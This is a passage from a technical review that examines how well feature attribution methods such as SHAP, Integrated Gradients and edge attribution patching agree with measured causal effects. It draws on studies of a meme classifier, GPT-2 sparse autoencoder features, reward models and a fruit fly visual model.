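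Overlapping concepts create a further mismatch. After "holocaust" is removed, the model may still recover much of the same information from "nazism". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues therefore transformed the concept vectors so that the removed one can't be reconstructed from the rest, a step they call de-confounding. They didn't apply it when computing the attribution scores, because they wanted those to reflect each concept's overall effect. The scores and the causal effects may thus describe different versions of the concepts. The mismatch doesn't rule out a high correlation, since saliency reached 0.859. It could lower the correlations of the other methods more, because they multiply by the concept vector or by its difference from a baseline.

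The study's appendix describes conditions under which path methods such as Integrated Gradients would match the causal score. The method must be applied to one concept at a time, with a zero baseline for that concept and everything else at its actual value. The model must also respond to a zero vector as it does to a zero weight. By completeness, the concept's attribution then equals the difference between the output with it and the output without it. But this calculation is leave-one-out, which needs two runs of the model and no path. The appendix equates the signed difference with the causal score, but the causal score is an absolute value, so the two can match only in size.

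Integrated Gradients normally moves all the inputs from the baseline together. According to the appendix, users typically treat the 18 concepts as a single input and start from random baselines. Random baselines could flip the signs of some scores, but input times gradient, which doesn't use them, did no better.

### What the simulator and the annotators add

The rankings with the best simulator scores have practically no correlation with the causal ranking. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues take this to show that an explanation can help predict a model's output without identifying its causes. That is possible in principle, as with Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system that highlights punctuation whenever its prediction is wrong. But the signs of the attribution scores could also have produced this result. If the scores explain whichever class the model predicted, a signed ranking in the four-concept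 example starts with "violence" when the prediction is "offensive" and with "funny" when it is "not offensive". A simulator could then read the prediction from the order. A ranking by absolute value is the same in both cases, so it doesn't reveal the prediction.

The simulator was also weak. Its F1 score was only 0.62 when it received the internal vector from which VisualBERT's final layers compute the prediction. That vector fully determines the prediction, so a good simulator should have scored much closer to 1. The study calculates comprehensiveness and sufficiency from the simulator's confidence, so these scores don't measure how removing a concept affects VisualBERT. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues themselves warn against judging the causal ranking by its simulator scores.

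The seven rankings also score about the same against the human annotations. Five concepts picked at random from 18 would include 5/18 of the relevant ones on average, a recall of 0.28, and every ranking's recall is within about 0.03 of this. For one antisemitic meme that the model classified correctly, GradientSHAP's top concepts included "racism", "holocaust" and "genocide", while none of the top five by causal effect were relevant. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues conclude that the model was right for the wrong reasons. This may be true, but random picks would also produce many such cases. If three concepts are relevant, five random picks miss all of them 35 percent of the time.

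### Features inside GPT-2

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, measured how well attribution methods agree with each other and how well they match causal effects. They studied GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters, on sentences from film reviews. They obtained 32,768 features from one layer using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature has a single meaning.

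To produce predictions to explain, they trained two small classifiers, called probes, to tell from these features whether a sentence was positive or negative. One probe was linear and the other had a hidden layer of 32 ReLU units. The nonlinear probe used 116 features that were active in at least 5 percent of sentences. They explained its predictions with DeepSHAP, Integrated Gradients and a version of input times gradient that subtracts a baseline, then averaged each feature's signed scores over 2,000 sentences.

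They then increased each of the 116 features in turn at the last token of the sentence and recorded how much this changed GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table gives Spearman correlations for the nonlinear probe. Only the last column takes signs into account.

| Method | With DeepSHAP | With Integrated Gradients | With size of effect | With direction of effect |
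|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 1 | 0.62 | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.62 | 1 | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Input times gradient | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.197 | −0.031 |

The methods' scores correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but their correlations with the size of the causal effects were at most 0.28. None of their correlations with the direction of the effects was statistically significant. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods should not replace causal tests. They ranked absolute scores when comparing sizes, so the sign problem in the meme study doesn't arise.

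However, the averaging removes most of what the scores measure. For the linear probe, the average score of feature j is

wⱼ × (mean of feature j in the 2,000 explained sentences − its mean in the 100 baseline sentences)

Both groups are random samples from the same dataset. If the baseline were perfectly representative, every score would be close to zero, however much the probe relied on the feature. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and a mean of 0.30 in the explained sentences. If its mean in the baseline sentences is 0.35, the score is −0.10. A different set of 100 baseline sentences with a mean of 0.25 would give a score of +0.10 for the same probe. DeepSHAP has this problem with the nonlinear probe too. Explaining sentence A against baseline B gives exactly the opposite scores from explaining B against A, so the scores cancel when both come from the same population.

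This may explain both why the averaged scores failed to predict direction and why the methods agreed so closely. The linear probe's raw weights, which don't depend on the baseline, did correlate with direction (0.410). All three methods used the same 100 baseline sentences, so the same chance differences affected all of them. If this explanation is right, the study is better evidence for the warning about agreement than for a general verdict on DeepSHAP.

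The scores for single sentences give better evidence because they do not cancel in this way. For each of 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed set features to zero one at a time and compared the effects with DeepSHAP's scores for that sentence. The mean correlation with effect size was 0.345. But many of the features were inactive, so setting them to zero changed nothing, and a method can get a good correlation just by giving them low scores. Among active features, the correlation was 0.077.

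DeepSHAP could have described the probe correctly and still produced that low figure, because the effects were measured on GPT-2's output, not the probe's. A probe can use information that GPT-2 carries but hardly uses when choosing between "wonderful" and "awful". A correct explanation of the probe would then predict GPT-2's behaviour poorly. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison because they wanted to learn about the language model. To test the explanation of the probe, they would have to change a feature and rerun the probe. For the linear probe, the change in output would equal the feature's weight times the change in the feature.

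A separate test measured whether SHAP scores for the linear probe, which can be calculated exactly, picked out the features whose activity changed when the text was edited. The edits either deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence or added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. The AUROC, which here is the chance that a changed feature outranks a randomly chosen unchanged one, was 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520, close to chance, for deletions. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction for 70 percent of insertions and 77 percent of deletions, so the model did respond to the deletions.

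Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, which makes each change hard to detect. Another possible cause is the position of the edits, since inserted words always came at the end of the sentence, where the study read the features, while deleted words could be anywhere. A fair comparison would insert clauses and then delete the same ones.

### Parts that act through other parts

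In some tests, attribution scores and causal effects are negatively correlated. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) examines reward models, which score the quality of answers and help to train chatbots. A reward model's final score is a weighted sum of the numbers in its last internal vector, and each part of the network adds its output to that vector. The score is therefore exactly the sum of the contributions from 64 parts (32 attention blocks and 32 multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs), the input embedding and a constant.

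To measure causal effects, Nadaf ran the model on a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. For each part of the model, Nadaf replaced its activity on the better answer with its activity on the worse one and recorded the change in the final score. The table gives Spearman correlations between the sizes of the contributions and the sizes of these effects for two reward models.

| Model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety |
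|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | 0.125 | 0.075 |

On helpfulness, Skywork's last three MLPs made the largest contributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91), but replacing their activity barely changed the score. Replacing the first MLP's activity changed it by 30.31.

Early parts of a model can have large effects because later parts depend on them. Suppose part A outputs 1, part B outputs five times A's output, and the final score is A + B = 6. A directly contributes 1 to the score and B contributes 5. But setting A to zero also sets B to zero, which lowers the score by 6, while setting only B to zero lowers it by 5. Both measures are correct, but they rank the two parts in opposite orders.

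Nadaf attributes the small effects of the late MLPs to redundancy, with parallel paths making up for the loss. Redundancy can't fully explain the last MLP's small effect, because only a normalization step and the final sum follow it. If its 5.60 is the amount it adds to the score of each answer, a simpler explanation is that swapping its activity between two answers changes little because it adds about the same amount to both.

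Nadaf acknowledges that each correlation comes from a single pair of answers. If two rankings of 64 parts were unrelated, Spearman's rho would have a standard deviation of about 0.13, so three of the six values could easily be chance. The value of −0.445 is very unlikely to be chance, but it may still be peculiar to one example. The contributions are a tempting substitute for replacing parts because computing them took about 10 seconds per pair on one high-end graphics processor, while replacing all 64 parts took 30 minutes.

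### Scores matched to the intervention

If attribution scores disagree with measured effects because the scores were computed for a different quantity, then computing them for the measured quantity should help. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) tested this on a model of the fruit fly's visual system. The model's wiring follows a map of the fly's neurons and has 604 types of connection between cell types, few enough to alter each one separately. Dhawan did this in ten trained versions of the model and measured how each alteration changed the motion the model detected in two kinds of striped stimuli.

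Dhawan either removed each connection's current or replaced it with that connection's average current during other films. These two interventions can produce different rankings of the same connections. Suppose connection A carries a current of 11 now and 10 on average, while connection B carries 3 now and 0 on average. Removing the current changes A by 11 and B by 3, so A ranks higher. Replacing it with the average changes A by 1 and B by 3, so B ranks higher.

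One of the attribution methods, edge attribution patching, is input times gradient applied to connections. Its usual score estimates the effect of removing a connection:

strength × gradient of the output with respect to strength

To estimate the effect of replacing the current with its average, Dhawan subtracts the estimated effect of the current that is put back:

replacement current × gradient of the output with respect to the current received

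The table compares the scores with the measured effects, averaged over the ten models and both stimuli. The last column shows how many of each method's top 20 connections are also among the 20 with the largest measured effects.

| Method | Score designed for | Intervention | Spearman's rho | AUROC for the top 20 | Top 20 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | removal | removal | 0.89 | 0.93 | 10.0 |
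| Edge attribution patching | removal | average | 0.13 | 0.93 | 9.7 |
| Edge attribution patching | average | average | 0.87 | 0.97 | 13.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | removal | removal | 0.70 | 0.94 | 9.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | removal | average | 0.06 | 0.92 | 8.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | average | average | 0.48 | 0.95 | 10.1 |

Switching from the wrong intervention to the right one raises Spearman's rho between edge attribution patching's rankings and the measured causal effects from 0.126 to 0.872. A researcher who had seen only the lower value might have concluded that the method doesn't capture causes at all.

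AUROC changed much less, from 0.933 to 0.970. The mismatched scores already separated the 20 most important connections from the other 584 quite well, even though they ordered the full list badly. This is possible because 20 connections are so few that a method could rank the right 20 on top, order the connections within each group at random, and still have a rho of only about 0.10. Rho also improved among the more important connections, rising from 0.132 to 0.783 for those whose measured effects ranked in the top 100.

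Integrated Gradients did worse than edge attribution patching, the simpler method, probably because of its path. It strengthens all 604 connections together, starting from a network in which none of them carries its normal signal. The experiment instead changed one connection in an otherwise intact network, which is also where edge attribution patching takes its gradients. Similarly, the theoretical analysis in the meme study's appendix found that Integrated Gradients matches the effect of removing a concept only if it handles one concept at a time.

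Integrated Gradients can still be useful when its baseline corresponds to the intervention. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) trained a small module to edit a language model's internal activity at each token. The edits imitate the effect of adding a suggestion to the prompt or removing one. They used Integrated Gradients to score each edit along a path from no edits to all edits, then switched off selected edits one at a time to measure their effects. The median Spearman correlation between scores and measured effects was 0.58 for a Gemma model and 0.68 for a DeepSeek model.

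These correlations cover only ten edits per response, five with the largest scores and five chosen at random. Including the largest scores makes a high correlation more likely than it would be across all edits. Im and colleagues also ranked the same edits by size alone, which gave correlations of 0.36 and 0.53. Integrated Gradients therefore added information about the effects beyond edit size, but for the DeepSeek model, size alone produced much of the correlation.

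### From internal parts to inputs

The GPT-2, reward-model and fruit-fly experiments attribute an output to internal parts of a network, so their correlations can't be read as estimates for words or pixels. The DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients formulas still apply to both cases, because the later layers of a network can be treated as a model whose inputs are the features that enter them. A word's score can therefore also fail to match a measured effect because the two use different baselines or outputs, or because signed scores are compared with unsigned effects. Nadaf's result applies less well to inputs, because changing an early part of a network changes the later parts, while an experimenter can delete one word and leave the others as they are.

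Gradient scores can closely match the effects of changing inputs. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) shifts each input of a transformer by one standard deviation and measures the average effect on the model's predictions. These effects correlate strongly with gradient-based scores on linear and nonlinear data, more so on linear data. This is expected, because the gradient is a natural estimate of the effect of a small shift. The result doesn't show that gradients would predict the effect of removing an input.

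The result is different if a change in one input is allowed to alter others. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) tests this on simulated data in which the causal relations between features are known. Suppose age affects income, and a model predicts loan approval from income alone. Changing only the age entry has no effect on the prediction, but a real change in age would also change income, and so the prediction. When such indirect effects are counted, ordinary Integrated Gradients does considerably worse for features at the start of these causal chains, while the paper's modified version has a nearly perfect Spearman correlation with the true effects. This doesn't show that Integrated Gradients is wrong about causal importance as defined in this report, which holds all other inputs fixed.

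Holding everything else fixed is harder for concepts in text, because a concept such as a job applicant's experience can affect many sentences. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generate texts from an explicit model of how concepts influence one another, building three datasets on disease detection, CV screening and workplace violence prediction. To measure a concept's effect, they change its value, update any concepts that depend on it, and have a language model write the text again with the same template and author persona. The causal effect is the difference between the explained model's outputs on the two texts.

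Their measure of ranking quality, order-faithfulness, tests whether the explanation correctly orders the effects of any two concept changes. For a single class, it works like Krishna and colleagues' pairwise rank agreement. Both the explanation and the measured effect keep their signs, which avoids the possible mismatch in the meme study.

Toker and colleagues tested several kinds of concept explanation on five models. The best were matching methods, which estimate a concept's effect by finding similar texts that differ in that concept and comparing the model's outputs on them. Even these left "substantial headroom" for improvement. For an earlier benchmark, CEBaB, people rewrote restaurant reviews to change one concept. Many popular methods did no better on it than a simple form of matching.

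Rewriting the text also shows how much a concept in the input matters to the prediction, which the meme study did not measure. Setting the weight of "violence" to zero removes the concept's vector but leaves the words and picture that suggest violence. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues tried to limit this during training by discouraging the model from classifying a meme by its text and image alone, but they still measured the effect of one internal signal. To measure the effect of the violence in a meme, an experimenter would have to remove it from the meme and run the model again.
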